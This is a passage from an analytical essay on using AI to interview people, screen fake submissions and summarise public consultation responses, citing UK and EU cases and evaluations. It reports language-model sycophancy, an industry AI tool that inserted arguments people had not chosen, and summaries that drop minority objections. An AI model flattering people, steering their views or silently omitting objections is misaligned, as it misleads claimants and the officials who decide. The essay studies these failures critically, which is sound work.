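| Human, online text | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, online text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each row is based on 16 or 17 interviews, with standard errors of around 0.3, so the difference between the AI's voice interviews and the human face-to-face ones could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that text chat is a poor medium for a human interviewer, so a council that replaces a meeting with text chat loses something whether a person or an AI conducts it.

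Guven and colleagues ran a stricter test of the typed version. They randomly assigned 41 university students to chat with either an AI or a human interviewer with some training, using the same guide, and told them which they had. The students described one time they got academic help they needed and one time they needed it but didn't ask. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce each question and the humans took 39, so in conversations of similar length the AI asked an average of 31 questions and the humans 14. The students wrote 65 percent more text in total for the AI. Their individual answers to the humans were longer (150 characters against 112), but that difference may be due to chance. Two coders found the answers about equally specific, but with so few participants the study cannot rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points on a 5-point scale.

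Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 who talked to a human did. It may be easier to refuse a machine, which would help people who feel pressured by an official. Or the students may have been tired, since seven of the AI interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions. In a hearing, the answer to a skipped question might have won the case, so a claimant should at least know why the question was asked and be able to return to it.

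On the first day, the AI repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long, irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and fixed the system. They had chosen a small model that can run on a researcher's own computer, which keeps confidential answers away from outside companies. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable. But an agency could not discard a hearing so easily, because it would have to notice the fault, tell the claimant and start again.

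### Seventy thousand job interviews

The largest experiment was in hiring. A job interview is a kind of hearing, though applicants have no existing right to the job. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, to an AI voice agent that disclosed at the start that it was an AI, or to a choice between the two. Applicants knew that human recruiters would evaluate every interview and make every hiring decision. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the company received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 that were assigned directly to the AI or a human.

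Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73 percent got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by humans, although the recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The AI's applicants were also 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, though they found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98 percent with human interviewers to 3.30 percent with the AI. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute much of the gain to the AI's consistency, since recruiters vary more in how they conduct the same interview, which adds noise to hiring decisions.

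Among applicants who could choose, 78 percent chose the AI. Most people in the hiring study by Claudy and colleagues wanted a human, but the machine in that study would have made the decision, whereas this AI only asked the questions. People may care more about who decides than about who listens. Convenience may also have played a part, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, since applicants could book the AI sooner.

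Two smaller findings matter more for a hearing than the main result. About 5 percent of the applicants who got the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and the system had technical problems in 7 percent of cases. An employer with thousands of applicants can tolerate such losses, but a benefits agency that lost 5 percent of its claimants this way would have denied them a hearing unless it offered them a person instead.

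Applicants also asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human recruiters. For hiring, this was an improvement, because applicants who asked many questions were less likely to get offers. In a benefits hearing, though, claimants find out what the official doubts by asking questions, so a smoother interview in which they ask nothing may be a worse hearing.

Finally, when an AI had done the interviewing, the recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test. They had some reason to, since they had not been in the conversation. But if an official deciding a claim did the same, the claimant's answers would count for less, even with a complete transcript. Properly reviewing recordings or transcripts also takes time. eWeek reports that the recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews.

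Even offering a choice of interviewer can cause a problem. Applicants who chose the AI had lower language and analytical scores, so an employer who knows which interviewer someone picked can infer something about their ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes further work on how the choice acts as a signal. Public bodies could avoid the problem by not telling the decision-maker who had asked for a person.

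### Where the questioning can go wrong

These averages can hide failures that affect particular people. An interviewer can lead someone toward an answer by asking "Were you worried about the noise?" when the person has mentioned only traffic. Geiecke and Jaravel told their model never to suggest an answer, not even a broad theme, but a model may not always follow its instructions. An authority also writes the interview guide, and it may have an interest in the answers. If Haringey had used an AI interviewer with a guide based on its booklet, the system might have asked every resident good follow-up questions about a choice the council had misdescribed.

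Language models also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found this in five leading AI assistants and traced it partly to training on human ratings, because people often prefer answers that match their views. If an AI interviewer tells a claimant "that sounds very unfair", the claimant may believe they have won the point and stop arguing, or not mention the letter that would have proved it. A good hearing officer instead tells the claimant which part of their story is hard to believe while they can still answer.

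In spoken interviews, when speech recognition gets a word wrong, the model bases its next question on the wrong word, and the error goes into the record. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial systems on recordings of American speakers and found that they got an average of 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved greatly since, so the size of that gap is out of date, but an average error rate still doesn't show whether errors cluster among people with one accent. Any authority using voice interviews would need to check for such clustering among its own residents and keep the audio. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) also identifies switching languages halfway through an answer as a risk.

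An AI's response to distress is harder to test. None of the people in these experiments was trying to keep something that an official proposed to take away. A hearing officer can see that someone is crying, stop, fetch water and arrange another day. A voice system like the one Jabarian and Henkel describe works from a transcript, so the model doesn't receive most of what a shaking voice conveys. Designers can program it to offer a break or bring in a human when certain words appear, but many people in distress go quiet or give short answers, which looks much the same in a transcript as having little to say.

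People who go off script pose a different problem, because they may be right to do so. Some of Haringey's respondents raised alternatives that the council had left out. Guven and colleagues' tightly controlled design is better for treating everyone alike, but it would tend to bring such people back to the official question. A looser design would let them talk, but two residents might then have quite different interviews. A reasonable compromise is to fix the main questions, end by asking what else the authority should have asked, and pass those answers on in full.

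### Who takes part

Most people never answer a consultation. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three governments' public consultations on AI policy. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Colombia's respondents were mostly academics. In Australia, individuals sent only 36 percent of the published comments, and firms and other organisations sent most of the rest. Aaronson and Moreno blame weak outreach, since none of the governments advertised widely. But outreach has limits. Haringey delivered its consultation papers by hand, and only about 3.5 percent of households returned the questionnaire.

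Low turnout matters when the people who don't respond think differently from those who do. The UK government's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping was largely about protecting children, but under-18s made up only about 1 percent of the individuals who replied. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), 42.2 percent of all respondents thought higher prices would reduce vaping among the young, compared with 70.2 percent of those aged 15 to 17 and 73.5 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds. Young people knew most about their own spending, but too few of them replied to have much effect on the overall result.

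A conversational tool could plausibly bring in people who don't fill in forms. Someone who reads badly could talk, and someone whose English is poor could use another language, which one model can offer at little extra cost. Geiecke and Jaravel's system interviewed 442 people in French before the 2024 elections, and 49 percent said they would prefer an AI next time, while 15 percent would prefer a human. The applicants in the Philippines who chose the AI had weaker test scores, which points the same way, because they may be the people most nervous about talking to a recruiter.

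But the people in all these studies were already taking part, as research participants or job applicants. None of the experiments measured whether a conversational tool reaches people who would otherwise have stayed silent. An authority could test this cheaply by inviting half its households to fill in a form and half to phone an AI interviewer, then comparing who responds. Until someone does, the warning in Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) still applies: analysing an unrepresentative group's views well does not make the group representative.

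### The vaping consultation

Making it easier to respond also makes it easier to cheat. The smoking and vaping consultation ran from October to December 2023 and received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care judged 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, to be fraudulent submissions by automated programs, and analysed the other 27,921. Of those who answered the question, 79.6 percent supported restricting disposable vapes. (Some other proposals had less support; 63.2 percent backed the plan never to let anyone born from 2009 onwards buy tobacco legally.)

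Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained more details through a freedom of information request and published them in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The fullest account of their findings is Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Nearly all the fake responses answered just three questions, all by ticking boxes, and more than 99.9 percent of them opposed restrictions. Had the department counted them, 81.3 percent of respondents would have seemed to oppose restricting disposable vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first documented case of its kind in public health. Nobody has established who was responsible. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and note that tobacco companies have organised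 mass responses before.

Press reports blamed AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore do not identify the technology, and a very simple program can tick three boxes. The department caught the fakes because they did not move through the form as a person would, many were duplicates, and they arrived in bursts from a few internet addresses. A language model could fill in all 27 text boxes differently each time, in the style of a worried parent or a former smoker. Maani told the *Guardian* that we don't know about the fakes we can't catch.

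The department's sorting was probably right, but the department refused to release the technical data behind its classification, so Maani and Gilmore could not check the sorting. Nobody outside the department could tell whether the 90,835 included a genuine respondent.

### Real people with someone else's words

The European Commission's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules shows how hard it can be to separate real responses from fake ones. It drew about 88,000 responses in a month, when similar exercises usually get fewer than 1,000. Dutch public broadcasters analysed more than 65,000 and concluded that AI had written 22,500 of them, mostly through a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The campaign, "Your Voice Your Choice", mentioned the company only in small print. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco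 consultation* (2026), smokers answered a few questions and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to send. Of the eleven concerns they could select, ten were arguments against stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added an argument the person had not selected.

This was, in effect, an AI interviewer with a biased guide. The people were real, and many probably did oppose the rules, but their reasons came from the menu. Campaigns did this long before AI. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that more than a quarter of individual vapers' submissions to a 2023 Australian government consultation contained text from an industry template. Software that rewords the template for each sender makes the copying much harder to spot.

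Not every surge in responses is fraudulent. When an EU consultation on vape taxes drew 18,480 responses, some commentators blamed the tobacco lobby. A writer in The Critic, a British magazine, replied that the taxes would affect tens of millions of people and that professional bot operators would have sent far more responses. An EU consultation on daylight saving time had received 4.6 million responses in 2018 without any conspiracy.

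### What it costs to keep fakes out

An authority that screens responses can make two kinds of mistake, admitting fakes and excluding real people. The vaping figures can be used to estimate the effects of each, assuming for simplicity that everyone answered the question on disposable vapes and that all the bots opposed restrictions. If the department had missed one bot in ten, about 9,100 fakes would have got through and apparent support would have fallen from 79.6 to about 60 percent. Missing one in five would have reduced it to less than half. Wrongly rejecting 1 percent of genuine respondents would have excluded about 280 people but hardly changed the percentages, so the department might never have noticed.

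A rule such as rejecting anything an AI wrote would often lead to the second kind of mistake. People who write badly, the Court's concern in *Goldberg*, have the most to gain from a language model's help, as do people writing in a second language. AI detectors also misjudge some people's writing more often than others'. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language, and on average the detectors wrongly attributed 61 percent of the essays to AI. Newer detectors may do better, but even a perfect one would establish only who chose the words, not whether a real person holds the view, which is what matters in a consultation.

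Checking who sent a response, rather than how it is written, has its own drawbacks. A requirement to prove one's identity would deter people without documents and anyone afraid of the authority, such as tenants complaining about their council. Limits on the number of responses per internet address would block people who share a connection, as in a care home or a library. Checking whether a form was filled in by hand worked in 2023, but it is becoming less reliable because real people can now ask an AI agent to complete a form for them. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the *Guardian* that whatever keeps bots out also makes it harder for real people to take part.

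Authorities can avoid part of the dilemma by leaving doubtful responses out of their counts but still reading them for their arguments. Fake responses do most of their harm by distorting the percentages, which an authority has no duty to follow anyway. A doubtful response may come from a real person and contain an argument nobody else has made, and experienced organisers say that one such insight can swing a decision. Even a response written by a tobacco company's software may contain a sound argument against a ban. Language models make it affordable to read every response, even when there are 90,000.

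This works less well for testimony. If a submission describes how vaping helped its author give up cigarettes after thirty years, its value depends on the author being real, and an authority that relies on it should check. Reading everything also exposes the authority's own software to text written to manipulate it. Screening takes staff and expertise that a national department has but a small council may not. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* by Black (2026), a Swansea councillor, quotes Maani and Gilmore's warning that consultations with fewer resources may be at greater risk. Decisions about care homes and schools usually rely on such consultations.

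## Do objections survive when an AI sorts and summarises them?

Even if an authority has asked the right question, reached the right people and excluded fake responses, it may still hold 5,000 genuine responses that its decision-makers will never read in full. A person or an AI has to summarise them, and an objection can be lost at that stage without the respondent or the decision-makers noticing. The UK government has built two AI tools to do this and published tests of both. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers the first. The second, Consult, was built by the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

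### From 5,000 responses to one report

Both tools imitate what human analysts do with written answers, which is to find the recurring themes and then mark where each one occurs. The work takes five steps:

1. **Generate themes.** The software splits the answers to a question into batches and has a language model list the points in each batch. The transport tool does this several times with the answers in a different order, so that one pass may pick up what another overlooked. A further step merges the lists.
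2. **Review the themes.** Officials read a random sample of answers, then reword, merge, drop or add themes.
3. **Map the themes.** A model goes through the answers one at a time and marks which of the approved themes each contains. In the transport tool several models vote, and a theme counts only if most of them mark it.
4. **Count.** The software reports how many answers contain each theme.
5. **Write the report.** Officials interpret the counts and pick quotations.

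The transport tool also lists what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that may matter a great deal for the policy. In an extra step, the Consult tool rewords any theme that takes a side until the label is neutral, according to DSIT's *Consult*, its official public record. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might yield the theme "freedom of choice". Neutral labels keep the list from favouring one side, but they also omit what respondents were claiming about freedom of choice.

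The transport department runs about 55 consultations a year, and coding the answers by hand typically takes more than half of each consultation's budget. The department estimates that its AI tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, and it has used the tool on 200,000 responses.

### Recall, precision and F1

Evaluators test a sorting tool by comparing its marks with a person's. Recall is the share of the items the tool should have marked that it did mark. Precision is the share of the tool's marks that are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It sits nearer the lower of the two, so a tool can't score well by marking everything or almost nothing.

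Here is how it works for four invented answers to a consultation on closing a school.

| Answer | Themes a reviewer marked | Themes the AI marked | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | traffic, class sizes, cost | traffic, class sizes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | traffic | traffic, cost | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | class sizes | class sizes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | asbestos in the other school | cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

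The average is 0.62. Both government teams average this way, answer by answer, so that long answers with many themes don't dominate the result.

The fourth answer may be the only one that ought to stop the closure. With four answers, missing it clearly lowers the average score. But suppose there are 1,000 answers and the other 999 score like the first three. The average is then 0.821 if the AI misses the asbestos and 0.822 if it catches it. An F1 score is a good measure of how a tool handles ordinary answers, but in a large consultation it barely changes when the tool misses a single decisive one.

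### The transport department's two tests

In the department's first test, which it calls the blind test, people and the AI worked on the same answers without access to each other's work. In the second, on live consultations, officials corrected the AI's output wherever they disagreed with it, and the department compared the original output with the corrected version.

| | Blind test | Live use |
|---|---|---|
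| Share of the people's themes that the AI had found (recall) | 75% of 165 | 90% of 480 |
| Share of the AI's themes that matched the people's list (precision) | 50% | 91% |
| F1 for mapping themes to answers | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In the blind test, recall varied between questions from 57 to 85 percent, which makes it hard for an authority to predict how well the tool will do on its next consultation. The low precision is harder to interpret. Half of the AI's themes matched nothing on the human list, and the department did not establish whether these were points that the analysts missed, points they thought too minor to list, or points that nobody had made. It also used another language model to decide whether two themes matched, and that model makes mistakes of its own.

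People who reviewed the mapping sometimes found that the AI had "read too much between the lines" or mistaken a critical answer for a supportive one. The department hoped to use the model's confidence to find the doubtful cases, but that confidence appeared to be almost total for every classification, including the wrong ones.

The department also checked whether the tool mapped some people's answers less accurately than others'. It compared about 1,200 people by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language and found no gap that mattered. The largest difference was under three points, in favour of some ethnic minorities. This is somewhat reassuring, but the participants were paid online workers, who can presumably all write an adequate paragraph. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only eleven were 70 or over, too few to analyse. The test also covered only mapping,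 so it didn't check whether the list of themes is more likely to omit some groups' points.

### Did the reviewers follow the AI?

The live figures are much better than the blind ones, and part of the gap has innocent explanations. The two tests used mostly different material, and the department upgraded the models along the way. Its live reviewers also knew the policy area, whereas many of the blind analysts were crowd workers.

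The more worrying explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Live recall is especially vulnerable to it because an omission counts against the AI only if a reviewer who has read the AI's list and a sample of the answers thinks of a theme that isn't there. The department acknowledges this risk, and its data allow a rough check because one consultation, on a national transport strategy, appears in both tests. In that consultation, the AI found about 75 percent of the themes on three questions in the blind test and 84 percent on 19 questions in live use, a smaller gap than the headline one.

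A second comparison uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On one question from the transport strategy, two researchers who coded independently reached 0.77 with each other, and the AI reached 0.60 with the human coding. On a survey of residents of Kharkiv, where researchers had started from the AI's marks, the AI reached 0.92 and the humans only 0.75 with each other. Each figure for agreement between humans rests on 50 answers, so this is thin evidence, but it is the pattern that anchoring would produce. (On eight questions coded blind by crowd workers, the AI agreed with each worker slightly better than the workers agreed among themselves. It seems to be about as good as a paid stranger and not quite as good as a trained colleague.)

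Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring directly. They asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccines in New York. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, as plain text or already highlighted on the screen, much as Consult shows reviewers its own themes to amend. The workers adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers then used those labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly, although the model itself had not improved. The suggestions made people more confident but did not save time. People took 54 seconds per quotation unaided and 66 or more with suggestions, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions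 were.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) offers some evidence the other way. Two annotators labelled the emotions in 40 short texts with the model's labels in view, and agreed with the model 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the labels were hidden, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer. But two people and 40 texts can't outweigh an experiment with 410. I think the two studies together suggest that anchoring is real and that it is stronger when the labels are more debatable. Labels for consultation themes are very debatable, so I would expect strong anchoring there.

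Transport officials running a consultation on the railways avoided the problem, perhaps unintentionally, by identifying the themes by hand first and then using the AI's list as a cross-check. This gives up most of the saving from using AI, but any theme the AI adds is a clear gain.

### Consult against its reviewers

Consult has been tested more than any other tool of its kind in British government, but its results look weaker when the comparison behind them is examined closely. The first live test was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) reported in *Consult Evaluation* an F1 score of 0.76 and found that reviewers left the AI's themes unchanged for 60 percent of answers. The median review took 23 seconds.

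In the largest test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on cuts and changes to disability benefits. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports a third test, on a review of the water industry.

| Test | AI against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
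|---|---|---|
| Scotland, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits, main responses | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first round | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second round | 0.86 | not measured |

The Incubator for AI concludes from figures like these that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process, but the design makes that conclusion too easy to reach. In the benefits test, both reviewers of an answer started from the same AI marks and made their own changes, so they would usually differ more from each other than either did from the AI. Reviewers left the AI's marks unchanged for 73 percent of answers. If two reviewers did so independently, both would leave them unchanged for only 53 percent, and they would match on other answers only where they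 happened to make the same change. They actually matched on 65 percent. Lower agreement between reviewers than with the AI was therefore close to guaranteed, however good or bad the AI was. The 65 percent figure does at least suggest that the reviewers weren't simply clicking through, since they would then have matched nearly always.

DSIT's record describes a fairer test, in which two policy advisers and the AI each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the correct labels. The AI agreed with the senior adviser on themes 62 percent of the time, while the two policy advisers did so 70 to 73 percent of the time. The AI was an early version running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

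The best-known figure comes from the water review, in which Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. Matching at least one of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. If every pair among three human groups agreed 55 percent of the time, any one group would match at least one of the other two on at most about 78 percent of answers. Consult's rate is about 5 points above that maximum, compared with 28 points above the rate at which the expert groups agreed with each other.

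The campaign responses in the benefits test answered questions such as what losing a disability benefit would do to the respondent's life. Agreement on these responses was uniformly poor in the first round but rose to 0.86 in the second, and the Incubator does not explain why. Officials may have improved the themes in between, as they did for the main responses, or single reviewers may have deferred more to the AI. The answers on which people and the AI agreed least were personal accounts of hardship, which are also the closest thing in a consultation to testimony at a hearing.

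Reviewers can probably check the marks on the screen in 19 or 23 seconds. In the benefits test, answers that took 10 to 20 seconds to review averaged 33 words, which most adults can read with time to spare, and reviewers spent longer on longer answers. But in that time they can't also consider whether the list of themes is missing something.

Consult is not yet as widely used as its publicity suggests. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team can't take on new consultations, is testing the tool on a few live ones, and plans a wider release in 2027.

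### Five responses in 5,000

Suppose five of 5,000 respondents point out that the school due to receive the extra pupils has asbestos in its roof, and the official who reviews the AI's themes reads a random sample of 200 responses. Each of the five has a 4 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is about 0.96 to the fifth power, or 82 percent. The official therefore has about an 18 percent chance of seeing the objection.

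| Answers the reviewer reads | Chance of seeing at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 120 | 11% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 500 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 2,250 | 95% |

The first row uses a sample of 120 answers because that is the transport department's example for a consultation of this size. The department calculates with 95 percent confidence that the sample will include every main theme, but it assumes that a main theme occurs in at least 5 percent of answers, which here means 250 people. To be 95 percent confident of finding a mention of asbestos, someone would have to read 2,250 answers. At the department's average of 160 minutes per hundred, that would take 60 hours for a single question.

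Sampling by people is therefore a poor safeguard for rare objections, as it was before AI. The transport department's guidance for manual analysis recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 answers. When a consultation is very large, some teams never read the rest. Even when people try to read everything, they make mistakes. In DSIT's labelling test, they made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 answers, including missing some altogether.

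The AI, by contrast, processes every answer, both when it generates themes and when it maps answers to them, and this is the best argument for using it. If it picked out a point like the asbestos only half the time, and the official kept the point on the list, the chance of the objection surviving would rise from 18 to about 59 percent. But nobody has published the real figure. The transport department reports that reviewers kept 90 percent of 749 golden insights, but these reviewers started from the AI's list and couldn't add a rare point that neither they nor the AI had come across. The blind test did not score rare themes separately.

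Even when the AI finds an objection, later steps can lose it. Transport officials dropped some themes during review as irrelevant or "too specific", and a decisive objection is often very specific. Once a theme is off the list, the mapping step cannot assign answers to it. In Consult's Scottish test, the tool could label an answer "Other", meaning that it gave a reason not on the list. The tool used this label 47 times, while the human reviewers used it 793 times, adding it to 14 percent of answers. In about a third of these cases, or roughly one answer in twenty overall, the AI had labelled the answer "No Reason Given". Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for plain negativity or by mistake, so the true rate of lost reasons is lower. When they looked back, they found that most of these points had been on the AI's first, longer list and had dropped out when the list was shortened.

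In the benefits test, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 percent of answers. The Incubator treats the low figure as a sign that the themes covered everything common, and it is probably right. But 4.5 percent of 70,738 answers is still about 3,200 that made a point no theme captured. The asbestos objection, if anyone raised it, would be among them. At a minute each, one person could read them all in a week or two, but only because people had already gone through every answer to find them. An authority that trusted the AI's own "Other" label would have far fewer answers to read, and most of the interesting ones would be missing.

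### When the AI writes the summary

Tucson's consultant used ChatGPT for a summary, and a written summary can go wrong in ways that a table of themes can't, for example by giving a view too much or too little space. The most thorough test is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced the DeliberationBank data set. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions, on subjects such as tipping and tariffs, and had 18 language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would suit a policymaker.

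For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked every participant whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Every model represented the views of these self-described minorities less well than other participants' views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for a question on how AI changes people's lives. By comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07. The researchers then used software to find unusual opinions, meaning answers whose meaning was far from the others'. One such person argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The gaps for this group were 0.03 and 0.04, while randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost none. Fewer than one in ten people belonged to both kinds of minority, so summaries seem to represent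 both people who feel alone in their view and people who really are less well, probably for different reasons.

Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. If an official pastes 5,000 comments into a chatbot, the last 4,900 may make little difference to the summary. Tools that map the answers one by one avoid this weakness.

People rated only some of the summaries behind these numbers. For the rest, including the minority comparison, the researchers trained a small model to predict how a person would rate a summary. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with real ratings, where 1 would be perfect. This is weak, though far better than the best general-purpose model's correlation of about 0.20. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 1,000 opinions, but systematic errors would not. If the scorer tends to give lower ratings when an opinion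 is phrased in an unfamiliar way, it would produce a minority gap even for a perfect summary. I think the minority gap is probably real, but its size is unknown.

### Newer models

Consult's record lists GPT-4o, and DeliberationBank covers models only up to the GPT-5 generation. Later tests suggest that the routine part of the job is close to solved. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models on labelling short texts. The best cheap ones agreed with the reference labels 97 to 99 percent of the time and cost a few dollars per 50,000 posts. But a text got a reference label only if three stronger models all agreed, so the test left out the debatable cases on which human analysts disagree. Small models that run on an office computer still did badly on sarcasm, and one got only 4 percent of the hard cases right. This matters to a council that wants to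 keep residents' letters off an outside company's servers.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested 46 models against human experts on 150 artificial interviews of the kind aid agencies conduct. Several models matched experienced human coders, but the models differed in how well they recognised needs that people expressed indirectly, needs outside the set categories, and concerns about safety or discrimination. Consult's Scottish test found the same weaknesses in less capable models and a different field.

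How many objections survive in a written summary also depends on the model. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) traced which arguments for and against a proposal survived in summaries of European parliamentary debates. In one debate, a critic attacked a report for favouring large companies and weakening social protection. The summary by Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, kept three supporting arguments and reduced the entire opposition to a single point, and someone who read only that summary would have had no reason to suspect that objections were missing. Claude Sonnet, a larger model, kept many more of them.

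According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), instructing a model to first work out how common each opinion is can improve its coverage of minority views, but less reliably in smaller models. *When Models Disagree* (2026) compares how several models handle the same American public comments, rather than picking the model that best matches one set of human labels, and examines whether their disagreements can guide human readers. This looks promising because a single model's confidence was no help to the transport department, but it would fail where all the models overlook the same thing.

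### Why a count is not a weighing

Even if the AI sorted the responses perfectly and correctly reported that 41 percent of respondents mentioned traffic, 30 percent class sizes and 0.1 percent asbestos, the decision-maker would know only how often people raised each subject. How much weight the asbestos objection deserves depends on whether the asbestos exists, whether it makes the plan unsafe and what removing it would cost, all of which the decision-maker would still have to find out. A single letter about asbestos may contain a better argument than two hundred letters about traffic that all make the same one.

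The two government teams seem to differ on how much the ranking of themes matters. The Department for Transport warns that because respondents are self-selected, a count doesn't measure public opinion, and that a common theme isn't necessarily more influential than a rare one. It advises officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of an exact percentage. Makinson and colleagues call the ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations" and are reassured that reviewers' corrections barely changed it. In the benefits test, the Incubator for AI left themes below 5 percent out of the ranking comparison, because small changes in a rare theme can move it several places. This makes sense if the ranking is what matters. But in Haringey, only about a dozen of nearly 1,300 responses (under 1 percent) proposed raising council tax. A ranking built this way would have excluded an alternative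 that the Supreme Court said the council should have told people about.

Reports can narrow the range of views further. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the water review, listed the top five themes in answers to an open question about what people wanted from the water system. The fifth was at 9 percent, so the list left out any rarer themes.

American law puts the argument before the number of people making it. Federal agencies that propose a rule must invite comments and answer the significant ones, as *DOCKET* (2026) explains, and one person can make a significant comment. In environmental reviews, experts read the letters and separate substantive points from the rest. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) scores an AI tool on how many of the experts' substantive passages it finds. A tool built to score well on that measure is more likely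 to keep the asbestos letter, which counts as much as any other substantive point. But deciding which points are substantive is a step towards weighing them, and a mistake there does more damage than miscounting a theme.

*DOCKET* gives a reason not to rely on a model to imagine objections instead of looking for them. In comments written by language models, about 60 percent of the claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent in people's comments, and claims from personal experience almost disappeared, at 0.8 percent. A model could therefore miss the asbestos objection, which would most likely come from somebody who used to work in the building.

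The counts are still of some use. Consult's dashboard lets officials open the original answers behind each theme, and an official who reads thirty answers on each theme, including the rare themes, will understand the arguments better than one who skims 200 at random. The practical risk is that officials will read only the counts. Whether the law lets a decision-maker rely on the summary alone is a separate question.

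In the water review, that risk fell on people who answered the standard questionnaire. The review received 50,114 responses, about 96 percent of them through campaigns. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. Questionnaire answers went through Consult, and the experts spent 22 hours checking its results, equivalent to under two seconds for each response received. A resident who made the same point on the form as a water company made in its letter therefore needed it to become a theme before it reached an expert.

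## Can an AI lead a discussion among many people fairly?

In a discussion, people answer each other as well as the authority, so they can test a claim, add to it or change their minds. At a public meeting about a school closure, a parent who knows about the asbestos can raise it herself instead of relying on an analyst to notice her letter among 5,000. Someone can then ask how she knows, and a builder can say he saw it too.

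That also makes a discussion harder to run fairly. In a meeting, unlike on a web form, one person's long answer leaves less time for everyone else. The chair picks the next speaker, decides when to move on and sums up at the end, and so influences what people think as well as what goes into the record. Good chairs are also expensive. Professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Software could make chairing cheap and let thousands of people take part, and designers have tried three quite different approaches.

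### Voting on short statements

Polis is open-source software for large online discussions. Participants can't reply to each other directly, which leaves little room for quarrels. A discussion goes like this:

1. The organiser posts a question.
2. Anyone taking part can add a short statement of their own.
3. The software shows each person other people's statements one at a time, and they click agree, disagree or pass.
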